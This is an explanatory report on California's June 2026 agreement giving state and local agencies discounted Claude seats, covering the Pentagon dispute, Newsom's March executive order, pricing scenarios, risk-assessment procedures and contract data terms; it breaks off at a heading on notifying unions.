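The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an adversary who might "subvert" a system, a term that is harder to apply to an open contract dispute than the other law's "manipulate". But the wording doesn't explain their disagreement over free speech. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority looked at largely the same events and concluded that it was responding to the company's position on the contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not cancel Lin's because it doesn't bind courts in California.

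### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in the petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's decision and with earlier Supreme Court cases.

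Legal commentators have given the request some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed its own panels' pro-executive rulings, and expected it to rehear this case too, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision on the request when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

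## December 2025 to June 2026: the governor's contracting order and the talks with Anthropic

On 12 December 2025, eleven weeks before Hegseth announced the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label for Anthropic, CDT invited companies to negotiate contracts for generative AI tools that staff could use in everyday office work. According to a summary by Starbridge (2025), a company that tracks government purchasing, CDT issued the invitation in support of Executive Order N-30-25, the July 2025 efficiency order. CDT expected the contracts to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions. Companies had to meet requirements on security and data residency (where a supplier stores its customers' data) and show that customers already used their product.

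Any qualified company could make a proposal, and CDT left open how many it would choose. In its description of the contracts, in BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025), CDT asked for discounts negotiated in advance and for bundles of tools designed around broad needs such as data security. A traditional contract would instead price each product separately.

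Proposals were originally due on 20 January 2026. BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025) lists six amendments that CDT made between 29 December and 2 February, mostly to give companies more time. CDT replaced the first amendment after four days. It restored its original requirements on "productive use", which probably concerned the evidence of existing customers, in the third. It answered companies' questions and revised the technical requirements in the sixth. The listing showed 33 days left until a 31 March deadline, so CDT had set that deadline by about 26 February, the day before Hegseth's announcement. The label therefore can't have caused the delay.

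### The order of 30 March 2026

Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 the day before the new deadline for proposals. In it he called for new safeguards on the state's AI purchases and told departments to use more AI. His office presented the order as a contrast with the Trump administration, which it accused of "contracting missteps" and of trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights.

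Newsom gave the Department of General Services and CDT 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. According to the text published by the California Governor's Office, a company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
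- AI models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, such as interference with voting, free speech or human autonomy, and unlawful surveillance, detention or discrimination

Newsom set no minimum standard for any of these. A company might pass by accurately describing weak safeguards, depending on how the departments wrote the certification. An opinion article in Industry Insider, a trade publication on government technology, supported the aim but warned that a certification alone is no guarantee.

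The certifications were also only proposals, which "may be incorporated" into state contracting where existing law allows. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes the order as "legally modest" for this reason. The one-line summary in the California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* overstates the order by treating new standards and certifications as a requirement.

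Several policy specialists expected the order to influence companies anyway, because the companies all want California's business, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, by the law firm Baker Botts, recommends that AI suppliers start preparing for the certifications and consider revising their governance policies. OpenAI welcomed the order, while Anthropic and Google declined to comment on it.

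Newsom also wanted recommendations by 28 July on the rules for suspending or barring contractors. His aim was to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. An accusation or an out-of-court settlement would presumably not be enough to exclude a company.

CDT had the same deadline for guidance on watermarking, which means marking images or video so that people can tell AI produced or significantly altered them. The guidance was for the state's own departments, but it had to follow the state's AI Transparency Act, which sets disclosure rules for providers of widely used generative AI systems (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The law became operative in August, shortly after the guidance was due. Watermarking has little bearing on the Claude agreement because the office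 work the state had in mind for Claude mostly involves text.

The remaining instructions required the Government Operations Agency and its departments to help employees get access to vetted AI tools for general work, expand training with companies and nonprofits, and update the state's digital strategy. They also had to develop a pilot website or app that would organize government services around events in a person's life, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. Finally, they had to publish a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data.

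### The review of federal designations

In the part of the order closest to the Pentagon dispute, Newsom told the state's chief information security officer, who works at CDT, to examine any "new designations" in which the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, CDT and the Department of General Services must issue guidance so that departments can still buy easily from the company. The officer may also review other federal purchasing changes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that this instruction has no deadline and creates a continuing duty.

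Axios read the clause as a clear rebuke of the Pentagon over Anthropic. But the word "new" may exclude Anthropic's case, because Hegseth made both designations in early March. Newsday also read the order this way, reporting that California would make its own decision "the next time" the federal government applied such a label. The Pentagon reconsidered one designation in early June and upheld it, which the state could arguably treat as a new decision. The governor's office did not mention any review when it announced the Claude agreement later that month.

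Neither of the Pentagon's designations restricted what California bought for its own use, so a state department didn't need this clause to buy Claude. *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, calls the clause the most consequential in the order because it empowers a state official to bypass federal designations, but this overstates the official's power. Guidance from the state could still reassure a purchasing officer who had read that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a danger.

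### What followed by the July deadline

It is hard to tell how much of this work the departments finished on time. The proposals on certifications and contractor rules were for Newsom, who did not require anyone to publish them, so the departments may have delivered them without a public announcement. The watermarking guidance and the privacy toolkit should be easier to trace, since departments across the state are supposed to use them.

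Two weeks after the deadline, the governor's office published a progress report, *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026). It refers to the 2023 and 2026 orders on generative AI in general terms but does not mention certifications or watermarking. This is only weak evidence that that work was late, because the report was mainly about the 2025 efficiency order.

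The clearest result of Newsom's March order was staff access to vetted tools. CDT opened the SITeS contracts to buyers on 29 June, a month before the deadline, though it had begun work on them long before he signed the order. Anthropic's promise of free training also fits his instruction to expand training through industry partnerships.

The new certifications did not apply to Anthropic's contract when Newsom announced it. The departments still had 29 days to recommend them, and the state would then have had to adopt them. The California Department of Technology's procedure for SITeS purchases lists the 2023 and 2025 executive orders as references, but not the March 2026 order. Under that procedure, the buyer assesses the risk, and the supplier does not have to attest to its policies on bias, illegal content or surveillance.

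CDT may have raised these subjects with Anthropic during the talks, and earlier state rules on generative AI remained in force. The state could also add a certification later, either by seeking an amendment to the contract or by waiting for the renewal. If the contract has the three-year term CDT proposed in December, it will run until about mid-2029. Anthropic would probably have little trouble explaining its surveillance policy, over which it had already lost its Pentagon business.

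### The talks and why Anthropic finished first

Ninety days passed between the deadline for proposals and the announcement of the agreement. Little is public about the talks in that period. BidPulsar's listings do not name the companies that responded to the invitation, so it is unknown how many did.

OpenAI later obtained a contract through the same program. The California Department of Technology (CDT) finalized it on 1 December 2026, according to *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI submitted a proposal by 31 March or entered the talks later. By the autumn, CDT's online catalog, the *CDT Procurement Exchange*, listed six suppliers of general office AI tools, with one offering each. The catalog covers several statewide contracts, so these six are not necessarily the companies that answered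 the December 2025 invitation.

Neither CDT nor the governor's office explained why Anthropic finished first. The state's familiarity with Claude may be one reason. In its June announcement, the governor's office listed existing uses at the Department of Motor Vehicles and the state's Medicaid agency, among others. State staff had also used Claude to develop Poppy, the state's own AI assistant. StateScoop reported that in June, California and Texas became the first states to join a $15 million Anthropic program that helps state and local governments find security weaknesses. These contacts would have made it easy for Anthropic to show that customers used Claude. But the state also had experience with Microsoft's Copilot and with OpenAI technology at Caltrans, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

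Departments' existing use of Claude also gave the state a financial reason to make a deal with Anthropic. Chris Given, CDT's director, told Politico that many departments would switch to the new contract and that this was "very much our intent", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026). He said the state wanted to negotiate the best possible price for tools it expected staff to use more.

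OpenAI's timing may also have mattered. Its December agreement with California builds on OneGov 2.0, a national discount offer for state, local and tribal governments that it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). OpenAI had not yet announced that offer in June, though it may have had a different one for California.

Given also told Politico that the Pentagon's label "just didn't come up" during the negotiations, according to The Next Web. This is plausible, because the label didn't restrict state purchases and Lin had blocked one of the two designations before proposals were due. But Given was defending a contract his own department had negotiated, and his remark covers only what the two sides discussed with each other. It would be surprising if nobody at CDT had considered the label internally, because Newsom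 had just told the department's security officer to review such designations.

### Which executive order the agreement rests on

The Next Web wrote that the March order "required companies seeking government contracts to demonstrate responsible policies" and called the Anthropic partnership the first major commercial agreement to emerge from that framework. CDT's contract documents cite the 2025 efficiency order instead.

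The dates and documents support the account given by the California Department of Technology (CDT). CDT was already exploring central contracts in July 2025, and it issued the invitation three and a half months before Newsom signed the March order. When the contracts opened on 29 June, CDT again cited the efficiency order as their basis.

The wording of the announcement also suggests a link to the December invitation. CDT had planned to structure the contracts around "key business use cases", such as operational efficiency, data security and the experience of state workers. In June, the governor's office used the same phrase and examples to describe the SITeS portal. It wrote that the partnership built on Newsom's orders on generative AI and government efficiency, and mentioned the March order only at the end, as something the partnership "supplements". In its August progress report, the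 governor's office listed the agreement among the results of the 2025 order.

Another problem with The Next Web's account is that the framework did not yet exist. Newsom had asked his departments to recommend what companies should certify, and they had until late July to do so.

The March order may still have helped. CDT had extended its schedule several times over the winter, and Newsom then set a firm date for giving employees access to vetted tools. That could have pushed CDT to finish the contracts. But proposals were due on 31 March, so CDT might well have reached an agreement by the end of June without the order.

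### Whether the agreement was a response to Washington

CDT had invited proposals before the Pentagon's label existed, so the state did not begin this purchase in response to the label. The state also did not design the program for Anthropic alone. OpenAI, which had its own agreement with the Pentagon, eventually sold to California through the same program. The March order was at least partly a response to Washington, but the agreement did not depend on the order.

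The June announcement does not mention Trump, the Pentagon or the supply-chain label. In March, Newsom had criticized the Trump administration in an announcement whose headline began "As Trump rolls back protections". His own statement in June focused on workers and said that AI should not replace "the human work of government". He also had political reasons to emphasize workers. Newsday had reported that union leaders pledged in February not to support him for president unless workers got more protection from AI.

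By then, Anthropic's relations with the federal government were also less consistently hostile than the contrast in the press suggested. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg News, reported that the government had recently allowed the company to restore some access to Mythos 5, one of its advanced models.

If the dispute affected the agreement, it may have done so mainly by giving Anthropic a reason to settle quickly and offer a good price. The label had worried many of the company's corporate customers, and a contract with its home state would help reassure them. No public account of the talks shows that Anthropic made concessions for this reason, and it had already offered the federal government a much lower price in August 2025, before the dispute began.

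## 29 June 2026: what the agreement gives and to whom

The governor's office set out the agreement's terms in two sentences of its 29 June announcement. Most of the rest covered the state's existing use of Claude and Newsom's record on AI. The announcement isn't binding, so what a department or city pays and receives depends on the contract and the order it places.

### The discount

The California Governor's Office first announced Claude "at a 50% discounted price", according to the release quoted in Fox Business' *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI*. A reader would naturally take this to mean half off everything a department pays for Claude. The office later changed the wording to "a 50% discounted price per seat", which covers the fee for each named user but not any separate charge for usage.

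The narrower reading is probably right, because someone in the California Governor's Office went back and added "per seat" to the release. Other official descriptions don't settle the question. On 8 July the California Department of Technology wrote that departments could buy Claude "at a 50% discount", and in August the governor's office left out "per seat" again. None of these descriptions mentions a discount on usage.

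The state also didn't say which price it was halving. Large Enterprise customers get custom quotes from Anthropic's sales staff, according to Zenken's *Claude Enterprise Contract Guide 2026*. If the discount is half off the list price, a small city that would otherwise have paid that price saves the full half, while a department big enough to negotiate its own discount saves less.

### Training and technical help

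The California Governor's Office described the technical help as "expert GenAI technical assistance and workflow input from Anthropic developers". Workflow input presumably means advice on fitting Claude into an office's existing work, such as where a summary would save time in handling an application. In July the California Department of Technology added "implementation support". It also clarified that cities and counties get the free training and technical help as well as the discounted price, which the governor's office had left vague.

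Neither office said how many training hours or developers Anthropic would provide, or which bodies would get help first. California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, as well as its state departments. If even a quarter of them bought Claude and wanted a developer's time, Anthropic would probably have to ration that time or rely on recorded courses and group sessions. Large departments and those that order early are therefore likely to benefit most from the help.

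The state had already developed more than 20 AI trainings for its workers since 2023, according to the governor's office. Anthropic's courses would presumably add instruction in using Claude. The company has a commercial reason to provide them for free, because employees who know what Claude can do are likely to use it more, and Anthropic normally bills Enterprise customers for usage. Good training can also save a department money by teaching staff to give Claude only the relevant pages of a long document.

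### Which public bodies can buy

In its purchasing procedure, the California Department of Technology opened the SITeS contracts to "state entities and local government agencies", a broader group than the agencies, cities and counties that Newsom's office named. State entities include departments under the governor's authority and others outside it, such as the offices of separately elected officials like the attorney general.

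Public universities are probably covered. In its online catalog of generative AI tools, the California Department of Technology defines a state entity to include public colleges and universities, but it wrote that definition for users of the catalog, not for the contract. The catalog's eligibility rules are an imperfect guide to who can order, because they don't mention local governments, which can buy Claude under the agreement. The question affects many people, since the California State University alone has nearly half as many employees as the state itself.

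CDT's notices on the SITeS contracts don't mention school districts. The State of California's *Software Licensing Program (SLP) Agreement* with one software reseller, by contrast, is explicitly open to "any city, county, special district, educational agency, local government body" and certain other public bodies. The shorter phrase in the SITeS documents may cover the same bodies. State law generally lets school districts use leveraged procurement agreements, so they can probably buy Claude this way, but a district would need to confirm this with CDT or in the contract.

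Coverage is least clear for the courts. Superior courts sit in each county but belong to the state's judicial branch, so they are not obviously local government agencies. CDT's catalog definition covers state offices, departments, boards and commissions outside the governor's control but does not name courts. The notices do not exclude them.

The contracts are also limited by purpose. CDT designed them for low-risk "general office productivity", which it defines broadly to include grammar correction, translation, scheduling, research and network analysis. Most government desk jobs involve some of this work.

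### Terms the state did not announce

The California Governor's Office promised "transparent pricing" on the SITeS portal but gave no price in its announcement. CDT gave none in its notices either. Several other basic terms are missing from both:

- **Products.** The announcements refer only to "Claude". An ordinary Enterprise seat includes Claude Code and Cowork, but neither office said that California is buying ordinary Enterprise seats. The federal agreement of August 2025 was more specific and named two products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, according to GSA (2025).
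- **Length and renewal.** CDT hasn't announced whether the final contract kept the three-year term and optional extensions it had proposed, or whether the half price would survive a renewal.
- **Minimum order.** Anthropic normally requires at least 20 seats for an Enterprise plan. A small town may have fewer than 20 employees who would use Claude, so a minimum could shut it out.
- **Total value.** Each public body places and pays for its own orders, so there may be no fixed total. The contract could still set a maximum.
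- **Number of users.** Neither office gave a count of existing users or a target for new ones.

The price and length of the contract may well be public, so these omissions don't show that the state is keeping the terms secret. The California Department of Technology (CDT) tells buyers that they can find each supplier's contract, with instructions for using it, on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website, and on CDT's own procurement site. BidPulsar lists the original invitation as ITN 37485, a number that may help in searching the state's records, but its copy has no attachments.

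The missing details make the discount hard to judge from the announcements alone. The announcements are consistent with half price for three years with no minimum order, or half price for one year on an order of at least 50 seats. The first would be a much better offer for a small city. GSA and OpenAI both published an end date for their later government discounts.

A half-price seat might include more than the basic assistant if Anthropic offered the kind of bundle that CDT had asked suppliers for. The governor's office said that CDT and the state's emergency services office were using Claude Security and Claude Code to check and repair state software. But it listed these tools among the state's existing uses of Claude, so their use doesn't show that a half-price seat includes either one.

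### What the discount is worth to a department with 200 seats

A department with 200 seats would pay half the normal monthly fee for each seat, plus usage charges if Anthropic bills these separately. The state hasn't announced the seat fee, so any estimate depends on assumptions about the plan.

If the department gets ordinary Enterprise seats with a list price of $20 a month each, the half-price discount would cut the cost of 200 seats from $4,000 to $2,000 a month. That would save $24,000 a year, no matter how much its staff use Claude. Morph reported the $20 price in November 2026, and it probably applied in June as well, because Anthropic had moved to billing usage separately by April.

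The percentage it saves does depend on usage. The table below uses three illustrative levels, with usage charged at the full rate.

| Average usage per person per month | Total usage charges | Bill with full-price seats | Bill with half-price seats | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | 40% |
| $20 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 | 25% |
| $100 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $22,000 | 8% |

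The department saves (*s*/2) / (*s* + *u*) of its bill, where *s* is the full seat fee and *u* is the average usage charge per person. The saving is half the bill only when usage costs nothing. It falls to a quarter when usage costs as much as the seat, and keeps shrinking as usage grows.

Most departments would have a mix of light and heavy users. Suppose 180 of the 200 are office staff who each use $5 worth of tokens a month, and the other 20 are programmers who each use $260 worth, based on the average of $13 per working day that Morph cited. Usage comes to $6,100 a month, and the discount cuts the total bill by about 20 percent, from $10,100 to $8,100. The programmers are a tenth of the users but account for 85 percent of the usage charges, so the department's costs depend far more on their usage than on the price of a seat.

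A fairly small increase in usage could cancel the saving. If average usage rises from $10 to $20 a person, the department pays $6,000 a month with the discount, the same as it paid before at full price. This might not be a bad result, since the staff may be getting more done. But a department that budgeted for half its old bill would be short of money.

Some unofficial guides to Anthropic's prices give a much higher seat fee. Atonement Licensing, a site about software licensing, gives $60 a month as the typical reference price for an Enterprise seat in 2026, and Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, gives the same figure. The figure may come from the older type of plan, in which a higher seat fee included some usage.

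If California negotiated half off a $60 seat that covers all usage, the bill for 200 seats would fall from $12,000 to $6,000 a month, saving the department $72,000 a year. If Anthropic charged for usage on top, at an average of $20 a person each month, the bill would fall from $16,000 to $10,000, a saving of 37.5 percent. Redress Compliance warns that customers who think of Claude mainly as a per-seat subscription tend to underestimate how quickly their usage costs grow.

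Atonement Licensing also estimates that a customer with 1,000 Enterprise seats and moderate usage would pay $620,000 to $780,000 a year. At $60 per seat per month, the seats alone would cost $720,000, so the lower end makes sense only if the customer negotiates a discount. California's largest departments could have expected some discount without the statewide agreement, so comparing their bills with the list price overstates what the agreement saves them.

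The $20 seat with usage billed separately is the more likely arrangement, because it was Anthropic's plan at the time and the governor's office described the discount as per seat. If so, the agreement makes it cheap to give many people occasional access to Claude but does little to reduce the cost of heavy use. Heavy users would benefit more from a discount on tokens, like the one GSA now lists for Claude and the one Constantin reported in California's later agreement with OpenAI.

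### Whether the agreement was the first of its kind

Newsom's office and CDT called the partnership "first-of-its-kind", a phrase GSA had used ten months earlier for its $1 agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic had already made an agreement with Maryland in 2025, which StateScoop called "similar." StateScoop wrote that it allowed state employees to use Claude to help reduce child poverty, make housing easier to get and improve public services. Maryland seems to have organized its agreement at least partly around particular social problems, whereas California negotiated a general purchasing contract for office work. StateScoop described Maryland's agreement in one sentence and didn't give the price or say whether cities and counties could take part. California may have been the first state to negotiate a Claude discount for its local governments as well as its own departments, but its announcement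 didn't claim this.

Local governments had another way to buy Claude. In August 2025 GSA added products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalog of pre-negotiated federal contracts. FedScoop reported that state and local governments could also use the listing. A California city could in principle have ordered Claude almost a year before Newsom's announcement, though without California's half-price terms.

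Other states had tested AI assistants for similar office work. TechRound reported, citing state figures, that employees in a Pennsylvania pilot of ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. In North Carolina, 85 percent of participants in a 12-week trial at the Department of State Treasurer had a positive experience. Both were trials, not statewide purchasing agreements, so they don't directly contradict Newsom's claim.

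The California Governor's Office also wrote in the announcement that Claude was the first AI productivity tool that would be available to all state agencies through the SITeS portal. This claim is more modest and easier to defend. The contracts took effect that day, so Anthropic was first in a new program. The claim would be weaker without the mention of the portal, because the state had already offered departments a free pilot of Copilot Chat and told them how to buy Claude and its rivals through existing channels.

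### Moving existing use to the new contract

Chris Given, CDT's director, wanted departments that already used Claude to switch to the state contract. How much a department gains by switching depends on how it pays now. A department that buys seats from Anthropic or a reseller can save half the seat fee and keep much the same product. A department that reaches Claude through its AWS cloud contract pays for what its programs use and may have no seats, so a discount on seats wouldn't reduce that bill. A Claude seat also wouldn't replace a specialized product built on Claude, such as the SymSoft search tool at the tax department's call center.

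Local governments that already had Claude faced the same choice. Orange County's $72,000 contract with Anthropic runs until 31 July 2028, according to Govly, more than two years after the state agreement began. The contract costs $24,000 a year, the same as 200 half-price seats at the assumed $10 a month, before usage. The county may still be better off with its own contract if the price includes usage. If it doesn't, the county could have a reason to switch early, if the contract allows it.

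The Los Angeles County Library was in a better position to switch to the state contract because its Claude licenses had already expired on 17 June, 12 days before Newsom's announcement. Govly's *LA County Library purchases Claude AI Team Prorated Standard User licenses* (2026) records that the library bought five licenses for Team, Anthropic's plan for smaller organizations, from the reseller Kambrian in March 2026. Five seats is well below Anthropic's usual Enterprise minimum of 20, so unless the state negotiated a lower minimum or included the Team plan, the library would have had to keep buying elsewhere or join a larger county order.

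The library's order also suggests that small buyers can pay a lot. Its $2,500 for five licenses over three months is about $167 per license per month, while Atonement Licensing gives the price of a Team seat as $25 to $30. The gap is large enough to doubt that the library paid $2,500 for the licenses alone. The round figure may be a spending limit, or it may cover something besides the licenses. A published statewide price would still give a small office something to compare with a reseller's quote.

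Given's plan also makes the agreement's effect on adoption harder to measure. PYMNTS described the agreement's goal as getting more government workers to use Claude by cutting the price. If a department moves 200 existing seats to the state contract, orders under the agreement rise by 200, but the number of people using Claude stays the same. Measuring any increase would require knowing how many state and local employees had Claude before 29 June, and neither the governor's office nor CDT gave that number when they announced the agreement.

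## How a department or city buys Claude under the agreement

The California Department of Technology's (CDT) ordering instructions, a short procedure called PS-033, apply to every contract in the SITeS program. A buyer first reads Anthropic's contract and the accompanying user instructions. A department under the governor's authority must then assess the risk of its planned use of Claude. Finally, the buyer fills in Form 20A, the state's order request for technology and telecommunications. According to CDT, state bodies submit the form through its online intake system, and local governments email it to its contract administrator.

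PS-033 doesn't mention a price quote, though a buyer would presumably need one to complete the order. Agencies that buy ChatGPT under OpenAI's December agreement request a quote and then submit the same form, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026). CDT receives a copy of every Form 20A, so it should be able to count the seats public bodies order.

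### Who has to assess the risk

Only bodies under the governor's direct authority have to do the assessment. CDT encourages others to do one, but a city can go from the contract to the order form without one, subject to its own spending rules.

Older state policy was stricter with state bodies outside the governor's control. A February 2025 version of the *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* in California's State Administrative Manual required every "state entity" to complete a risk assessment before awarding a generative AI contract, unless a statute or policy exempted it. The definition included public universities and the offices of separately elected officials. PS-033 may count as such an exemption, but in it CDT also tells all SITeS buyers to comply with the manual, so a cautious purchasing officer at a university might complete the assessment anyway.

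### The three risk levels

The main form is SIMM 5305-F, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). A department uses it to assess the kind of data involved, what it wants the AI to do, and how much harm a security failure would cause. It rates the harm under FIPS 199, a federal standard that covers leaks, unauthorized changes and loss of service. The highest of the three ratings sets the overall risk level, so a use with little security impact is still high-risk if it involves confidential data.

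| Level | What puts a use at this level | Examples on the form | What an executive-branch department does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data, and no role in decisions unless an expert checks the output against the original source | Summaries, grammar correction, translation, spam filters | Keeps the assessment on file and places its order |
| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the output leads to decisions in public programs, supports other decisions without an expert check, or involves a critical or public-facing system | Code generation, chatbots, customer service, eligibility assessments | Sends the assessment to CDT and waits for its review; CDT may ask for a consultation |
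| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Medical and financial records, water treatment ratios | Sends the assessment to CDT, consults it and waits for its recommendations |

For low-risk office work, a department can use a shorter risk assessment form, SIMM 150. The California Department of Technology (CDT) introduced it in the fall of 2025 with ready-made categories of use to tick, which it said would reduce the workload (*New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms*, 2025). The form is 14 pages, half the length of the full one. Departments can't use it for anything that involves personal or confidential data or automated decision systems, or that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare.

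Departments have conflicting instructions about whether to submit a low-risk assessment. PS-033 says, "Do NOT submit the GenAI Risk Assessment to CDT." But the instructions on both forms say to submit it at every risk level, as does California's *How to do a risk assessment*. PS-033 is newer than either form and deals specifically with SITeS purchases, so a department that orders Claude should be safe following it.

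### Example: summarizing public reports

Suppose a state department wants 30 policy analysts to use Claude to summarize published research. The California Department of Technology's short form, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), includes this use among its ready-made examples as "summarizing public articles or white papers".

The department names the supplier, product, model version and license tier, then ticks the summarization category. It must ensure that a qualified person reviews each summary and that readers can tell AI produced it. The suggested safeguards also include having users open the source and confirm that the information is there. If Claude can fetch pages from the internet, the department must restrict it to California government sites, so an analyst who wants a summary of a federal report would have to upload it.

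The department's chief information officer and information security officer sign the form. The department also needs a privacy assessment that it can produce on request and an acceptable-use policy that covers generative AI. It files the paperwork, submits Form 20A and receives its seats without CDT review.

If the analysts use the summaries to support a decision, such as which research grants to renew, the use stays low-risk only if an expert checks each summary against the original report. Otherwise it becomes moderate-risk, and the department has to send the full form to CDT.

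### Example: deciding who qualifies for a benefit

Suppose a department wants Claude to help staff decide who qualifies for housing assistance. The full form lists "service eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance" as moderate risk even when the department uses no personal data. But staff would probably want to give Claude actual applications, and the names, addresses and incomes in them make the use high-risk.

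The department must then complete a second part of the form with about 20 mandatory safeguards. For example, a person must verify the output, the data must stay in the United States, the supplier must not use the data to train commercial models, and the department must be able to keep providing the service if the AI fails. The department also explains how it will find false statements in the output and how an applicant could correct or appeal an error. Senior technology and security officials at its parent agency sign this part.

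The department must consult CDT and wait for its recommendations before proceeding. PS-033 doesn't specify whether the department has to follow them. After the purchase, the manual requires staff to verify any AI output they use in a decision. It also requires messages to the public that AI wrote or substantially altered to include a disclaimer and a way to reach an employee.

A county could buy Claude for the same purpose without completing the form or consulting CDT, because the state's AI review does not apply to counties. This gap is significant because county offices handle applications for food assistance and Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. Counties must still follow privacy law and the rules of each benefit program.

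### Do coding, security and Medicaid work fit?

The California Department of Technology designed SITeS for low-risk office work, but several uses of Claude that the governor's office highlighted on 29 June go beyond such work.

The full form puts code generation and code analysis at moderate risk, partly because AI can introduce bugs and security holes that staff don't notice. An ordinary Enterprise seat includes Claude Code, so a department that buys seats for office writing may get a programming tool that its low-risk assessment doesn't cover. CDT requires a new assessment if a department later turns on features beyond those it described. The simplest solution would be to switch off Claude Code for everyone except programmers and assess their use of it separately.

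Security work could fall at any of the three risk levels. Intrusion detection and malware filters are low-risk examples, and CDT's definition of office productivity includes "network analysis". CDT and the emergency services office use Claude to scan source code for weaknesses, which is moderate-risk because it is code analysis. The use becomes high-risk if the material includes network diagrams or security logs, which the state treats as confidential.

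The California Governor's Office described the Medicaid agency's use of Claude only as "internal workflows". Rewriting a public procedure manual would probably be low-risk, but anything involving patients' records would be high-risk. The state manual also requires executive-branch departments to forbid staff from entering confidential data into "commercially available" generative AI. Taken literally, this rule could prevent departments from using Claude with patient records, but it was probably aimed at consumer tools, since the risk form provides for AI systems that process confidential data once a department has put safeguards in place.

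These agencies did not necessarily break the rules. The governor's office listed the projects as existing uses and did not claim that the agencies had bought Claude for them through SITeS. The agencies could have used a cloud contract or their own agreement with a supplier.

It is less clear whether a department can now use SITeS for such work. CDT's instructions for SITeS purchases include moderate- and high-risk uses, which implies that some could go ahead after review, but CDT explicitly allows only "eligible low-risk tools" to proceed. CDT may also be interpreting the program's limits broadly, since Faisal reported that OpenAI's SITeS contract covers tools for building AI into government services, which goes well beyond helping staff draft documents. A department with a higher-risk project would be wise to ask CDT which contract to use before ordering seats.

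### Contract terms on data and security

California's standard terms for cloud services include a section on generative AI. Departments that buy directly from an AI company have to use these terms, so Anthropic's statewide contract probably has them or something similar. The state and Anthropic may have negotiated changes, which is a good reason for buyers to read the contract itself.

The California Department of General Services' *Information Technology General Provisions Cloud Computing Services* (2025) treats what users enter and what the software produces as state data. To prevent disputes over AI output, the supplier agrees that text generated from a state employee's prompt is not a derivative work of its training data. If a court rules otherwise, the state gets a permanent, royalty-free license to use the text for government purposes.

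The supplier may not train or improve its AI with "non-public" state data without the state's written permission. The contract defines public information as anything that state law doesn't exempt from disclosure, so an unpublished memo about office parking could count as public and fall outside the ban. Other restrictions on the use of state data may close this gap. Departments must also tell users to opt out of model training where a product offers the choice.

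The security terms are more detailed:

- The supplier stores state data in the continental United States and may not allow remote access from elsewhere without the state security officer's written approval.
- Either the supplier or the state must encrypt personal and other non-public data, both in storage and in transit. The state is responsible unless the contract documents assign the task to the supplier.
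- The supplier reports a data breach within 48 hours of concluding that one has probably occurred, and pays for notifying the people affected unless the state was at fault.
- It lets the state inspect and test its systems, and pays for an independent security audit after a breach.
- When the contract ends, it gives the state 90 days to retrieve its data before destroying what remains.

These requirements are meant for moderately sensitive data, although CDT designed SITeS for low-risk work. A department with more sensitive data needs a security officer's approval to change the terms.

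The supplier is also liable for harmful "hallucinations", meaning false or misleading output that the AI makes up, though a separate section limits the supplier's liability. The promise seems broad because Claude can make errors in any document, but a department that skipped the required human review might have trouble blaming Anthropic for a mistake.

If parts of the contract conflict, the state's general provisions take priority over the supplier's documents, such as its acceptable-use policy. Anthropic could update its online terms without the state's signature, but not in a way that made the service less functional or secure. It could probably restrict how a department uses Claude, as it did with the Pentagon, as long as the restriction was in the contract from the start and didn't contradict the state's terms.

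Some of what staff type into Claude could also become public. California's public records law covers information that the government prepares, owns, uses or retains, and the contract uses the same broad definition. A prompt asking Claude to improve a draft press release could therefore be open to a records request unless an exemption applied. The contract recognizes cities, counties and districts as buyers, but it defines protected "State Data" as data "owned by the State", so a city's lawyers would want to confirm that the protections cover its data too.

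### Notifying the unions

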